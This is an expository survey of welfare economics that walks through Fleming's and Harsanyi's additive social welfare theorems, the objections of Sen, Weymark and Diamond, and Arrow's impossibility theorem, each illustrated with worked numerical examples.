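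An example shows that the remaining postulates do not lead to a sum. Suppose levels of well-being can be compared between people, and an evaluator of a two-person society counts the lower level twice and the higher level once. Starting from zero, let Ann's rod be a rise to level 1. Bob's steps then end at levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and so do Ann's. If each of them takes two steps, both are at level 3, and the score is 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. If Bob takes five steps and Ann takes none, he is at 9 and she is at 0, and the score is also 9. In a sum, every step would add the same amount, so four steps could not score the same as five. This evaluator satisfies all five postulates, yet no way of numbering Ann's and Bob's levels turns her ranking into a sum.

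### The general theorem and continuity

Gérard Debreu (1960) and W. M. Gorman (1968) later proved more general versions of the result. As Blackorby and colleagues state it in their 1999 survey, if a society has at least three people, and if the ranking is continuous and satisfies the Pareto principle and separability, then x is at least as good as y exactly when

g₁(u₁(x)) + … + gₙ(uₙ(x)) ≥ g₁(u₁(y)) + … + gₙ(uₙ(y)).

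Here uᵢ is any numerical record of how well person i fares, and gᵢ is a continuous function that increases with uᵢ. In the example above, u is income and g is its base-2 logarithm, up to a constant. If the evaluator is also impartial, so that it makes no difference which person is at which level, the same g can be used for everyone. Blackorby and colleagues call the resulting rules generalized utilitarianism.

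Gorman's theorem concerns overlapping groups. If one can judge changes for Ann and Bob without knowing about Cat, and changes for Bob and Cat without knowing about Ann, then the whole ranking must have an additive form because Bob belongs to both groups. The theorem generalizes the exchanges in the table.

Continuity means that tiny changes in people's levels cannot suddenly reverse a strict preference. It guarantees that an exactly offsetting step exists. Leximin, which is not continuous, ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person and looks at the next worst-off only to break a tie. With everyone else's level fixed and higher, levels of (1.1, 2) for Ann and Bob are better than (1, 100), and so are (1.01, 2) and (1.001, 2). But when Ann's level reaches exactly 1, (1, 2) is worse than (1, 100). No gain for Bob, however large, is exactly as good as a small gain for Ann, so the second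 question in the procedure has no answer. Leximin still satisfies Postulates A to E, so the postulates as Harsanyi lists them don't suffice for the theorem, which also needs continuity.

The theorem also needs enough possible outcomes. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Debreu's version requires that at least three people care about something and that each person's possible outcomes form a range without gaps. For example, if Bob's employer offered only two salaries, neither might match Ann's gain. Mathematicians have since found versions that replace these conditions with algebraic ones.

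The resulting numbers are cardinal in the sense explained earlier, and their common unit comes from the evaluator's own trade-offs. Choosing a different rod changes everyone's unit by the same factor, and each person's starting point can be set anywhere. Gains are therefore comparable between people but levels are not, and comparable gains are enough to rank outcomes by the sum of welfare.

### Mutual measurement, cardinal utility and the uses of the scale

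Fleming gave the proof under the heading "Mutual measurement of welfare and well-beings", which describes the procedure well. He uses a gain for Ann to measure Bob's gains, then uses one of Bob's gains to measure Ann's. Social welfare is the sum of these measurements, so individual well-being and social welfare are measured together.

He discussed "fundamental measurement of welfare" separately. In measurement theory, a measurement is fundamental if it does not rely on measuring something else first. Length can be measured this way by laying identical rods end to end, but density must be calculated from mass and volume. Counting steps resembles counting rods, except that anyone can check that two rods are equally long by putting them side by side, while whether two steps are equal depends on the evaluator's judgment. An evaluator with different values would divide the same range of incomes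 into different steps, as in the table of the two evaluators.

Cardinal welfare differs from cardinal utility, and Fleming treated the relation between them as a separate question. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility comes from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose Ann finds £20,000 for certain as good as a coin toss between £10,000 and £40,000. On her utility scale, £20,000 is then halfway between the other two incomes. The evaluator who multiplies incomes also puts it halfway, at 1 between 0 and 2, but for the evaluator who adds incomes, the halfway point is £25,000. Fleming's postulates do not cover gambles, so they give no reason why either evaluator should follow Ann's attitude to risk. Harsanyi's theorem links the two scales by requiring both Ann and the evaluator to satisfy the axioms for gambles.

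Fleming closed his paper by discussing the uses of cardinal welfare. An additive scale makes it easier to judge a policy, because only the gains and losses of the people it affects need to be counted. Blackorby and colleagues observe that each subgroup, such as a generation, then has its own ranking, which is consistent with the ranking for society as a whole. A region could judge decisions that affect only its own residents without considering how well off people elsewhere are.

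They describe another condition, the population substitution principle, that leads to the same additive form. Under this principle, society's ranking never changes when everyone in a group is given the same representative level, chosen so that the group taken by itself is equally well off overall. For the evaluator who multiplies, Ann at £10,000 and Bob at £40,000 are together as well off as both at £20,000, whatever Cat's income is. A statistician could then report a single figure for each region without losing anything that affects the final ranking.

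### What the numbers measure

The size of a step depends on the evaluator's trade-offs between Ann and Bob, not directly on how Ann and Bob feel. The two evaluators in the example might agree completely about how satisfied Ann is at every income, but one still puts £40,000 at 2 and the other at 3 because they disagree about how much of a loss to Bob would be worth a given gain to Ann. So the numbers cannot be evidence for the evaluator's trade-offs. If she says that Bob's gain is better because it has more utility, she is only repeating her judgement that it is better.

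The postulates also do not determine whether utilities are added or multiplied. Ranking by the product of incomes is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, as we saw with Bergson and Samuelson. Conversely, replacing each utility u with 2 to the power u and multiplying the results gives the same ranking as adding the original utilities. Fleming proved that a separable ranking always has an additive scale, but not that an independent measure of well-being would have to be that scale.

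Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) make this objection in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*. Even if well-being has numerical amounts that an evaluator can compare between people in every respect, they argue, separability and impartiality lead only to a sum of g(well-being), where g can be any continuous increasing function and can differ between evaluators. If g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, the rule is prioritarian. One can relabel g(well-being) as "utility" and call the result a sum of utilities. They note that Harsanyi regarded this as a kind of utilitarianism, but the ranking can differ from the ranking by total well-being. Suppose two people have well-being of 1 and 9 in x, and of 4 each in y, while nobody else is affected. Total well-being is higher in x, at 10 compared with 8. If g is the logarithm, however, y ranks higher, because the sum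 of the logarithms increases with the product, which is 16 in y and 9 in x.

Deriving the plain sum requires another premise, that the ranking stays the same if everyone's well-being is multiplied by the same positive number and increased by the same amount. The product violates this premise. If we add 100 to every level, x has a product of 101 × 109 = 11,009 and y has 104 × 104 = 10,816, so the product now ranks x higher. Among the impartial separable rules, only the plain sum always satisfies the premise.

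In the 1980 paper, Blackorby and colleagues see no compelling reason to accept this premise. It amounts to assuming that evaluators don't know where the zero of well-being lies or how large its unit is. But an evaluator surely knows more about her own life than about other people's, so a realistic limit on information would differ between evaluators. They also cite Sen's worry that deriving moral principles from limits on information might be "a confusion of ethical and epistemological considerations". If well-being does have a zero point, an evaluator's inability to find it is a poor reason to think it doesn't matter. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that one common argument for the plain sum, which appeals to risk neutrality, isn't available here because Fleming's theorem doesn't use probabilities.

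The postulates also allow unequal weights. Robbins's Brahmin could give his own gains ten times the weight of other people's and still satisfy all five. Harsanyi acknowledges that the postulates leave the relative weights open, and that further postulates could settle them only to the extent that there is an objective basis for comparing people's utilities. Requiring impartiality would rule out the Brahmin's weights if both sides agreed on when two people are equally well off, but they disagree about that.

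### Should bystanders matter?

The postulates do exclude rules that weight people by rank. Suppose an evaluator of a three-person society multiplies the worst-off person's well-being by 3, the middle person's by 2 and the best-off person's by 1, and adds the results. She has to choose between an outcome where Ann's level is 1 and Bob's is 5, and one where Ann's is 2 and Bob's is 3.2. Cat's level is the same in both.

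| Cat's level | Score of (1, 5) | Score of (2, 3.2) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×0 + 2×1 + 1×5 = 7 | 3×0 + 2×2 + 1×3.2 = 7.2 | (2, 3.2) |
| 10 | 3×1 + 2×5 + 1×10 = 23 | 3×2 + 2×3.2 + 1×10 = 22.4 | (1, 5) |

Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1.8 in both cases. If Cat is at the bottom, Ann's gain counts double and Bob's loss counts once, so the change is worth making. If Cat is at the top, Ann's gain counts three times and Bob's loss counts twice, so the change isn't worth making. The ranking reverses when Cat's level passes 4.4, although the change doesn't affect Cat.

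Blackorby and colleagues discuss a family of such rules, one of which corresponds to the Gini index, the most familiar measure of inequality. For three people, that rule uses weights of 5, 3 and 1, and the ranking reverses here too. If Cat has 0, (2, 3.2) beats (1, 5) by 9.2 to 8, but if she has 10, (1, 5) wins by 30 to 29.6. Every rule in the family is continuous, treats people impartially and satisfies the Pareto principle. All of them fail separability, and only separability, except the plain sum, which is the case of equal weights.

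Defenders of separability question whether an evaluator should need to know about Cat. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Fleming valued the condition because it lets us disregard our ignorance about parts of the world we cannot affect, and he gave Martians and people in the far future as examples. If Cat is a Martian, the rank-weighted evaluator has to find out how well off Cat is before she can advise Ann and Bob.

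Blackorby and colleagues prefer the example of people who are dead in both alternatives, with the same birth dates, lifespans and lifetime well-being in each. It seems very hard to believe that a decision about pensions should depend on how well these people lived. In a model that keeps track of time, the weak condition that such decisions be independent of the well-being of the dead can replace full separability in deriving the additive form. Average utilitarianism faces a similar complaint, the "Egyptology" objection, when population size can change. A new person at level 5 raises the average if everyone who has ever lived averages 4 and lowers it if they average 6, so whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

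An egalitarian can reply that inequality is a relation between people, and one cannot tell how unequal a society is by looking at only two of its members. Whether Ann is the worst off or somewhere in the middle is a fact about the outcome, even if nothing we do will change Cat's level. On this view, not knowing Cat's level makes the outcome harder to judge, but it doesn't show that her level is irrelevant. The reply is stronger for neighbours than for Martians and ancient Egyptians. An egalitarian might limit the comparison to people who live in one society at one time, but she would then have to say how to draw that society's boundaries.

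The rank-weighted example is awkward for egalitarians, though. When Cat moves from the bottom to the top, Ann becomes the worst-off person, and one would expect helping her to become more urgent. Yet her weight falls from twice Bob's to one and a half times Bob's. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 avoid this, since the worse off of two neighbours in the ranking always has twice the weight of the other. Cat's level still matters when it lies between the other two. With these weights, (1, 5) scores higher than (2, 2.5) if Cat is at 0, by 7 to 6.5, but lower if she is at 3, by 15 to 16.

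Fleming returned to the subject in 1957 with a further argument for separability, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe as resting on two premises about uncertain prospects. One is that two gambles are equally good if they are equally good for each person. The other is a dominance principle, on which a gamble that turns out better whatever happens is the better gamble. A coin toss with the figures from the first table shows how these premises create trouble for the original weights of 3, 2 and 1:

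| Levels of Ann, Bob and Cat | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | (2, 3.2, 0) | (1, 5, 10) |
| Second gamble | (1, 5, 0) | (2, 3.2, 10) |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of 1 or 2, Bob has an even chance of 3.2 or 5, and Cat gets 0 on heads and 10 on tails. Nobody has any reason to prefer either gamble, so by the first premise they are equally good. But the rank-weighted evaluator scores the first gamble higher on both heads (7.2 to 7) and tails (23 to 22.4), so by dominance it is better. She therefore cannot accept both premises. One can construct the same kind of gamble against any rule that lets a bystander's level reverse a ranking.

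Most people will find dominance hard to give up, so critics of separability do better to attack the other premise. Włodek Rabinowicz, and Marc Fleurbaey with Alex Voorhoeve, are among those who accept the Pareto principle for final outcomes but not for gambles. Suppose one coin toss leaves Ann and Bob both at 10 or both at 0, while another leaves one at 10 and the other at 0. Each person has the same chances in both, but only the second is certain to end in inequality, so an egalitarian may think it worse. An egalitarian who thinks so can resist Fleming's later argument, but must accept that one gamble can be worse than another without being worse for anyone.

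## Harsanyi's derivation from choices under risk

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived an additive rule from judgements about gambles, whereas Fleming had derived his from judgements about outcomes that are certain. Harsanyi's theorem holds for two people as well as larger groups, and it doesn't assume separability. He thought it gave utilitarianism a foundation that the classical utilitarians had never supplied. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person, but never argued for adding them rather than combining them some other way.

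Utility here means von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the number derived from a ranking of gambles. The main dispute about Harsanyi's result is whether this number also measures well-being.

### The aggregation theorem

Suppose that each member of a group ranks prospects in accordance with the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does an evaluator who judges what is best for the group. Suppose also that if every member finds two prospects equally good, the evaluator finds them equally good too. This is Pareto indifference, applied to gambles as well as to certain outcomes. It follows that the evaluator's utility for any prospect p is

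W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is a fixed weight. The constant b only moves the zero point, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that it breaks down when people's beliefs differ.

Pareto indifference by itself allows negative weights. An evaluator who ranks prospects by Ann's utility minus Bob's counts every benefit to Bob as a loss, but she still satisfies the condition, because two prospects get the same score whenever Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them. Harsanyi noted in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate.

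In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato describes how stronger conditions restrict the weights. If the evaluator ranks p at least as high as q whenever everyone does, no weight is negative, but she may still give Bob a weight of zero. Positive weights require strong Pareto, which combines Pareto indifference with the Pareto principle, again applied to gambles.

The weights may still not be unique. If Ann and Bob rank all gambles alike and we give them the same utility numbers, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5. To fix the ratios between the weights, we need two prospects for each person such that she prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them.

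### A proof for two people

The algebra in Harsanyi's own proof is hard to interpret. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs only a few gambles over fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has utility 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a = 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is s = 0.5.

The evaluator also needs a scale, so she gives 1 to the outcome in which both get bananas and 0 to the outcome in which both get coconuts. Let w be her utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v her utility for the reverse. Suppose she finds these two outcomes equally good, with w = v = 0.5. We want to find x, her utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

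Consider two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Anti-correlated gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each finds the gambles equally good, so by Pareto indifference the evaluator does too. The rest of the proof consists of calculating each gamble's value to the evaluator.

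1. The correlated gamble gives an even chance of x or 0, so its utility is 0.5x.
2. In the anti-correlated gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Ann finds an apple as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, and Bob has a coconut either way. By Pareto indifference, this outcome is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the outcome worth w. Its utility is aw = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
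3. By the same reasoning, tails has a utility of sv = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
4. The anti-correlated gamble is therefore worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.25, or 0.275.
5. Since the gambles are equally good, 0.5x = 0.275, and x = 0.55.

In general, 0.5x = 0.5aw + 0.5sv, so x = aw + sv. The evaluator's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, with weights w and v. When both get bananas, a, s and x are all 1, so w and v must add up to 1. Here x is 0.55, so giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is as good as a 55 per cent chance that both get bananas, with coconuts for both otherwise. If the evaluator set w at 0.7, v would have to be 0.3, and x would rise to 0.57.

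The proof gets addition from the rule that a gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Pareto indifference then extends addition from benefits that Ann and Bob receive in different states of the world to benefits they receive together. Fleming needed a third person to show that steps add up, but Harsanyi needs only the coin. However, the proof requires the two gambles to be equally good, and anyone who cares whether Ann and Bob win or lose together will reject that.

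The proof also assumes that outcomes can be combined freely, so that Ann can have an apple whether Bob has a strawberry or a coconut. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before he stated it in 1992, although Michael Resnik had pointed it out in 1983. The assumption often fails in practice. If a town builds a bridge, for example, Ann cannot have the bridge while Bob goes without. Later proofs avoid the assumption, but they require harder mathematics and their weights may not be unique.

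### Where the weights come from

Like Fleming's steps, the weights reflect the evaluator's own trade-offs. If we double all of Bob's utilities, we must halve his weight to keep the ranking the same. So we can't tell whether she counts Ann and Bob equally until we measure their utilities in a common unit. Greaves accepts the objection that Harsanyi has derived at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, even if each person's utility is a good measure of their well-being.

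Harsanyi thought that an evaluator who satisfies his conditions must act as if she compared people's utilities, even if she lacks the facts to do so objectively. John Broome once argued that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey thought one could derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject both views, and the fruit example supports them. The evaluator had to judge how good it is for Ann to get a banana while Bob gets a coconut, but she never had to say which of them would be happier.

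If levels of well-being can be compared, impartiality makes the weights equal, much as it allowed everyone to share one function in Fleming's theorem. If having Ann at level 3 and Bob at level 8 is as good as having Ann at 8 and Bob at 3, the rise from 3 to 8 adds the same amount to the evaluator's total whichever of them receives it.

The economist Amartya Sen complained that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on the particular utilities being added, whereas a utilitarian fixes equal weights in advance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, responded by proving a version for a rule that must rank prospects for every possible combination of utility functions. If the ranking of two prospects depends only on people's utilities in those two, a single set of weights applies to every combination. Requiring the rule to treat people symmetrically then makes the weights equal.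 But fixed weights make sense only if different people's utilities are already comparable.

### The impartial observer

Two years earlier, Harsanyi (1953) had published a different argument in a two-page note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. He proposed that a judgement about social welfare is the preference someone would have if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Mongin and Pivato explain the motivation with the example of a poor person who recommends an income distribution that favours the poor. Others cannot tell whether she is being impartial or looking after herself.

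In 1955 he added that this observer must take on other people's tastes along with their circumstances. If she imagines being Bob, she has to value a strawberry as Bob does. This became the principle of acceptance, which Harsanyi stated in full only in 1977: an observer who knew she would be in Bob's place would rank prospects exactly as Bob ranks them. If she also obeys expected utility theory, the value of a prospect p is

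W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p)),

where Uᵢ is a utility function for person i on the observer's scale.

To use the formula, the observer has to compare being Ann with being Bob. Suppose she puts being Ann with a coconut at 0.1 and being Ann with a banana at 0.9, and being Bob with the same fruits at 0.3 and 0.7. Acceptance then determines the values in between. An apple lies 60 per cent of the way up Ann's range, at 0.58, and a strawberry lies halfway up Bob's, at 0.5. An equal chance of being Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry is therefore worth 0.54. Going from a coconut to a banana counts twice as much for Ann as for Bob, even though the chances are equal, because the observer thinks the fruit makes twice as much difference to Ann.

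Harsanyi thought this argument revealed more about the nature of morality than the aggregation theorem did, but he noted that the theorem's philosophical assumptions were much weaker and "almost trivial".

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in it. But he rejected the assumption that they have an equal chance of occupying each place. That assumption requires something like Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Rawls thought that people who know nothing about their prospects have no basis for assigning any probabilities, so someone behind the veil can't assume she has one chance in a million of being the worst-off person. He concluded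 that she should judge a society by its worst position.

One can answer Rawls by making equal chances part of the definition of impartiality instead of inferring them from ignorance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore call Rawls's grounds for banning probabilities spurious. Mongin and Pivato think this answer defeats the purpose of the argument, which was to use as few ethical assumptions as possible. The added assumption seems acceptable, since an observer who gave herself a 90 per cent chance of being Ann would hardly be impartial. If observers may choose their own probabilities instead, different observers will use different weights, and the argument gives no way to tell which of them is right.

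Rawls also raised a problem of personal identity that is harder to answer. An observer who gives up all her own preferences has little left that makes her a particular person, so it is unclear whose judgement we are asking for. Mongin and Pivato add that Alice can take on some of the features that shaped Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. Prasanta Pattanaik observed in 1968 that even observers with perfect imaginations could arrive at different social rankings if their own attitudes to risk differed.

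### Sen and Weymark's objection

Both of Harsanyi's theorems end with a sum of utilities, but utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not connected the two. Utility might, for example, be the square root of well-being, as it was for the cautious person described earlier.

Suppose we can measure Ann's and Bob's well-being on a common scale and have to choose between 5 units for each of them and 10 for one with none for the other. Total well-being is 10 either way. The table compares the sums of utilities under three relations between utility and well-being:

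| Utility | Sum for (5, 5) | Sum for (10, 0) | Better distribution | Better for one person: 5 for certain, or a coin toss for 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to well-being | 10 | 10 | Equally good | Equally good |
| Square root of well-being | 4.47 | 3.16 | (5, 5) | 5 for certain |
| Square of well-being | 50 | 100 | (10, 0) | The coin toss |

Harsanyi's premises are compatible with every row, but only the first row is utilitarian. The second is prioritarian.

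Weymark raised a related point about calling the evaluator's rule a sum. When outcomes are certain, the squares of the utilities would represent Ann's and Bob's rankings equally well. The evaluator's rule would then be a sum of square roots, much as Bergson and Samuelson's W changed form when the utilities did. The unsquared numbers are convenient for calculating expected utility, but this alone does not make them amounts of welfare.

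In a 1977 reply to Sen, Harsanyi called this way of talking a "cumbersome camouflage operation". He argued that if people and policymakers both obey the axioms, we maximise a weighted sum of people's utility functions, and refusing to call those functions welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians. His complaint would be fair if well-being could be measured only through choices between gambles. But if it has another measure, the choice between (5, 5) and (10, 0) depends on how utility relates to that measure, and Harsanyi assumes that the two coincide.

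The theorem still matters without that assumption. In each row of the table, the two distributions compare in the same way as the two prospects for one person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the right attitude to inequality in well-being must match the right attitude to risk in well-being. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to say that caution is better for people, and a utilitarian has to deny this.

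### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The utilitarian therefore needs a further premise, which Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. Utility then rises in a straight line with well-being, and the first row of the table is the right one.

Broome himself finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. It implies that someone with a good life would have no reason to decline an even chance of doubling her well-being or losing all of it.

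Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Together with impartiality, Harsanyi's premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being and Bob's utility equals his. If one of them gets 4 units of well-being and the other gets none, impartiality requires that it not matter who gets the 4 units. They would give Ann a utility of 2 or Bob a utility of 4, so Ann's utility must have twice the weight of Bob's. But 9 units would then give Ann a weighted utility of 6 or Bob one of 9, so it would matter who got them, contrary to impartiality. If everyone must share one attitude, risk neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor boldness.

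This gives risk neutrality some support but doesn't establish it. A mild caution shared by everybody would also satisfy the premises, although anyone defending it would have to say how much caution is correct and why it is the same for everyone. The argument also works better for what is good for people than for what they prefer. Harsanyi started from preferences, and people differ in how much risk they like.

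### Does well-being have amounts of its own?

Broome's main answer to Sen and Weymark is that if well-being has no amounts until someone chooses a way of measuring it, we can use Bernoulli's hypothesis to define those amounts. If Bob finds a strawberry exactly as good as a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, then by Broome's definition the strawberry lies halfway between the other two in well-being. Broome compares such a case to a pair of scales on which a banana and a coconut balance two strawberries.

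Greaves defends Harsanyi in a similar way, but thinks that "well-being" already referred to some quantity, though usage did not settle which one. She compares it to "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity theory replaces Newton's mass with two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, and only the second changes with speed. Newtonian usage does not settle which of them "mass" referred to, so a modern textbook that uses the word for one of them makes it more precise without changing the subject. In her view, Harsanyi did the same for "well-being", and his only fault was not explaining that he was doing so. She also thinks his scale has an advantage over, for example, one based on the firing rate of neurons, because his comes from judgements about how much a change matters to a life.

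Her argument weakens the charge that Harsanyi confused two well-defined quantities, but how far it succeeds depends on what people can judge without thinking about gambles. Greaves calls it a platitude that a hundred dollars does more for someone on the breadline than for someone comfortably off. Suppose people can also judge directly that going from x to y improves a life exactly as much as going from y to z. If they still prefer y for certain to a coin toss between x and z, the sizes of the gains cannot explain their caution, and Sen's question is substantive. If such judgements are too vague or inconsistent to fix a scale, Greaves's answer is much more convincing.

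Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach and grant Sen his independent measure. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that are certain by the sum of people's well-being, without considering risk. They then assume she can extend her ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions.

That assumption is very strong. Suppose everyone ranks gambles by the expected square root of their welfare. The classical utilitarian finds (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, so under expected utility theory a coin toss between the last two is as good as (5, 5). But Ann and Bob both prefer 5 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0, so by strong Pareto (5, 5) is better than the coin toss. The classical utilitarian therefore cannot meet Harsanyi's conditions in this society.

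Fleurbaey and Mongin prove the general result. A utilitarian who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must rank riskless outcomes both by the sum of well-being and by a weighted sum of utilities. Given some conditions on continuity and on how much people's interests vary, both can hold only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of her well-being. Any other evaluator who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions for these people must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

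Their argument derives the link between utility and well-being, which earlier defenders had added as an axiom. Greaves objects that the argument presupposes a definite, independent quantity called well-being, and she denies that there is one. A prioritarian can object that the argument assumes a utilitarian can accept Harsanyi's conditions. If caution really is better for people, no utilitarian can accept them, and the theorem counts against utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently deny the assumption, and they know of no other utilitarian who would. This reply answers Sen on Harsanyi's behalf, but it gives non-utilitarians no reason to become utilitarians.

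### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the evaluator's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and nothing distinguishes their claims, so giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. If the evaluator tosses a coin for the dose, the independence axiom implies that replacing "Ann gets it" with "Bob gets it" leaves the toss equally good. Bob then gets the dose on both heads and tails, so tossing the coin is as good as handing the dose to Bob.

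Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. He accepted the axioms for individuals' choices about their own lives but denied that an evaluator has to follow them when she chooses for several people.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 in an article whose title asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they did not, and that people who decide for others should meet standards of rationality at least as high as those for their private affairs. Such standards do rule out carelessness and inconsistency, but this doesn't show that Diamond's preference is irrational, because his evaluator has a reason for it, which is that Bob had a chance.

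A better defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss may be easier to bear than being passed over. If being passed over lowers Bob's utility from 0 to −0.1, handing the dose to Ann gives a total of 0.9, while the toss gives an expected total of 1. The toss is then better, and preferring it violates no axiom. This defence fails if the unfairness doesn't affect Bob's wellbeing. Ann and Bob are then equally well off whether Ann gets the dose by toss or by decree, so an evaluator who prefers that she get it by toss violates Pareto indifference.

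If a toss is always better than handing over the dose, Diamond's evaluator should toss again after the coin lands in Ann's favour, and she would never give the dose to anyone. She can stop after one toss by taking into account that Bob has already had his chance, but then she too has to distinguish outcomes by how they came about.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, compare two ways of revising Harsanyi's formula. One applies a curve to each person's expected utility, so that unequal chances lower the score. The other responds to an objection by Marc Fleurbaey, who cares about inequality after the coin has landed. For each possible result, it finds the equal level of utility that would be just as good, and then averages these levels over the chances. Suppose there is also a weaker treatment that could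 help both patients, and each of them finds it as good as an even chance of the dose. With the square root as the curve, the scores are:

| Rule | Give Ann the dose | Toss a coin | Treat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Curve applied to each person's expected utility | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equal level that is as good, averaged over results | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

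The rule in the second row ranks the toss above giving Ann the dose, as Diamond does, but it doesn't rank treating both above the toss, even though the toss is certain to leave one of them without help. The rule in the third row ranks treating both above the toss, but it doesn't rank the toss above giving Ann the dose. The second-row rule drops expected utility theory for the evaluator, and the third-row rule drops the Pareto principle for gambles, since Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the toss and the weaker treatment. Grant and colleagues prove that with three or more people and sufficiently varied preferences, only the utilitarian rule belongs to both families. An evaluator who values fair chances and also dislikes unequal results therefore needs a rule outside these families.

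## Choosing between the sum, the product and the worst-off

Fleming and Harsanyi started with an evaluator who could weigh one person's gain against another's, and they showed that her ranking must have an additive form. In 1970 Amartya Sen instead assumed that we have a number for each person's well-being in each outcome and know which comparisons between these numbers are meaningful. He asked which rules could rank the outcomes using only those comparisons.

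His social welfare functional takes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a ranking. If two lists differ only by a permitted change of scale, they contain the same information, so the functional must return the same ranking for both. In symbols, F(φ(U)) = F(U), where F is the functional, U is the list and φ is the permitted change of scale. Blackorby and colleagues explain that the ranking can then depend only on what all the equivalent lists have in common. For example, if we may multiply Bob's utilities by 10 and leave Ann's alone, "Bob is better off than Ann" may be true on one list and false on an equivalent one, so the ranking can't depend on it.

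Bergson and Samuelson's W could work with ordinal utilities because its form changed whenever the utility numbers changed. Sen's rule keeps the same form when the numbers change, which leaves far fewer possible rules. Most of the theorems below also assume welfarism, so a rule only has to rank lists of utilities such as (3, 0) and (1, 1).

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem covers the case in which nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. It applies to any finite group of at least two people who face at least three outcomes. No rule that always gives a complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four of these conditions:

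- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, x ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.

A two-person example in Sen's framework shows why. Ann has utility 3 in x and 1 in y, while Bob has 0 in x and 1 in y. Suppose a rule ranks x higher. If only the order of each person's utilities matters, we may change Ann's 3 and 1 into 1.01 and 1, and Bob's 0 and 1 into 0 and 1,000, and the rule must still rank x higher. We can change the numbers in the same way to produce any other conflict in which Ann prefers one outcome and Bob the other, so the rule must always rank Ann's preferred outcome higher. If it had ranked y higher at the start, it would always have to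 follow Bob's preference instead.

A tie isn't possible either, given the stronger Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if someone gains and no one loses. If x and y tied, they would have to stay tied when Ann's 3 became a 4, but that change makes x better.

d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, proves the general result. With the stronger Pareto principle, the only possible rules put people in a fixed order of priority. The first person decides, the second decides whenever the first is indifferent, and so on.

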